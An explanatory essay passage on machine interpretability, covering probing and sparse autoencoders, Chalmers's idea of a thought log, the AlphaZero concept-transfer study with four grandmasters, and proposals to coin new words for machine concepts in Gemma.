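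In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained simple classifiers to identify which squares held black or white pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that a classifier would output white instead of black for a particular square, the network's moves suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represented the position.

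To train a classifier like this, researchers must choose a proposition and know when it is true, so the method can find only contents that humans can already state.

*Sparse autoencoders* do not need such a list. They are networks that learn to represent another network's activity using very many units, only a few of which are active at once. In a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified the matching activity in the model, it kept bringing up the bridge.

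Just under half the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Chalmers allows that some of the rest may carry information that is useful to the network but hard to interpret. Others might be fragments of familiar concepts or by-products of the method, so a unit that resists interpretation is not necessarily an alien concept. Even a complete list of concepts would not be a thought log, because it would leave out how the concepts combine and whether the machine believes or wants the result.

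Chalmers names several other obstacles. No complete theory explains what gives mental states their content. A system may have infinitely many beliefs, so a log would have to omit most of them. What a state is about may also depend on the system's surroundings. In a thought experiment by Putnam, a person's exact duplicate lives on a planet where the seas contain a different liquid that looks like water, so the duplicate has beliefs about that liquid and none about water. A log based only on internal facts would not record the difference.

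Some of a machine's states might not be attitudes to propositions, or might belong to kinds that have no everyday names. Chalmers would log them as propositional attitudes in his generalised sense. Perception is harder to log because its content may be too rich for language. Chalmers suggests that the log might have to give its reader the experience of redness or, failing that, specify the colour mathematically.

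He does expect one principle to apply to any system with beliefs and desires: it will tend to do what it believes will get it what it wants. He thinks this is part of what believing and desiring are. If so, humans could partly interpret even a machine with a very strange psychology from its actions.

He would use a new notation for contents our language can't express, but it would help only people who could learn to read it. A log that recorded every attitude a machine had could therefore still be unintelligible to its readers.

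### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became much stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless recovered many human chess concepts from its internal activity. Humans and AlphaZero learn very differently, but they arrived at some of the same concepts, presumably because they faced the same problem.

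Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans didn't already have. They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each unit in a layer of the network. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. For each concept, the researchers took a continuation it preferred and some that it judged worse, and searched for the simplest *v* such that

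> v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse one. The product measures how strongly the concept is present. The condition therefore selects a concept that is always present at least as strongly in the preferred continuation as in the worse one. For concepts AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.

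This produced many candidates, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then do better on new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving less than 2% of the original ones. The second test shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but it doesn't rule out that a human has had the idea.

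The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's best players. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a position illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

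| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 or 16 |

(The published figures are inconsistent about how many positions the fourth player attempted at the end.) The players' combined number of correct answers rose from 13 to 24. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

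In one position, a player made the natural move of a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move exposed Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. This player solved none of the four positions for the concept at first, but solved two of the four new ones after studying AlphaZero's play.

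Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. They report that players improved by an average of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far the average might be off by chance) of 0.12. But their own counts of the concepts on which players improved or got worse imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests. There was also no comparison group, since all four players saw AlphaZero's continuations. The players might simply have learned to look for slow, surprising moves, as the researchers acknowledge, although grandmasters do that anyway. Kramnik had also helped write the 2022 study, so AlphaZero's style was not new to him.

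The players may have learned to use concepts that nobody can define. Schut and colleagues could describe them only roughly, for example as manoeuvres that span the whole board. They point out that any description in existing words will make a new idea sound like an old one. The players may still have understood the concepts, since people often learn from examples what counts as a good joke or a graceful sentence without being able to define either.

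An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a failed lesson on a concept that involved valuing space on the board above winning back lost material. A player found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but missed its move in another position afterwards. The researchers thought the concept might be inherently difficult and need more examples. They also noted that AlphaZero never tires and gains nothing by winning quickly, so some of its plans may be too long and complicated for humans to learn easily.

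### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn machine concepts from example positions, but other machine concepts may be harder to illustrate. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for them. A new word would be shorter than a description and could combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". It would also remind researchers that a machine's concept may differ from the human one it resembles. Researchers who call a unit "sentiment" because it responds to positive and negative reviews may assume too quickly that it tracks what people mean by the word.

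The researchers tested the idea on Gemma, one of Google's language models. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted its numbers using pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so the new word had no effect unless somebody used it.

Two of the words carried human concepts to the machine. One made Gemma much better at writing answers of a requested length between 400 and 1,000 words, which it had never managed in tests without the word. The other made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. Its guesses varied much more with the new word.

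A third word was meant to convey one of Gemma's concepts to humans. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained the word on the highest and lowest scorers so that it would mean something like "good by Gemma's standards". They then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense and answers that were "extremely not" good. Gemma gave the first group an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2, compared with its usual score of 4. The difference is small, but the word combined sensibly with "not", which was not used in its training.

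None of these experiments tested whether a person had learned anything. A reader could learn from the sample answers that Gemma rated effusive answers highly and gave refusals low scores, but that is easy to say in English. For now, the third word is rather like "gloobish", because it lets people refer to a machine's concept before they know what it is.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in existing words, even if the description is long and cumbersome. They also say that a new word helps only if the concept is just beyond what people already understand, so that they can learn it with some guidance. Their proposal therefore helps with concepts that are awkward to describe, but it offers little help with any that people could never understand.

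### When a lesson fails

If even one person learns a machine's concept, then humans can learn it. The grandmasters' results, if they hold up, show that people can learn a concept before anybody has a word or a definition for it, but not that people could learn every machine concept. The researchers chose concepts that another network could learn and taught them to the people most likely to understand them. The machine and the grandmasters also played the same game, with the same board, rules and clear definition of winning.

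A failed lesson proves much less. The players did not improve on five of the concepts, but they had seen only four examples of each and had limited time. More examples, a better teacher or a different pupil might have helped. Even after many failures, someone might still succeed, just as someone may yet decipher Linear A.

A failure to learn the concept would be more informative if people stopped improving no matter how many examples they saw or who taught them, while a second network mastered it from the same examples. The cause would then probably be the learners rather than the teaching. If psychologists could trace the failure to a known limit, such as how many connected ideas a person can keep in mind at once, there would be good reason to think that unaided humans could not learn the concept, though an implant might remove the limit.

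One concept beyond human reach would not make the whole machine uninterpretable. AlphaZero's goal, for example, has always been easy to interpret. Even the grandmaster who had not thought of its bishop move knew that the program was trying to win.
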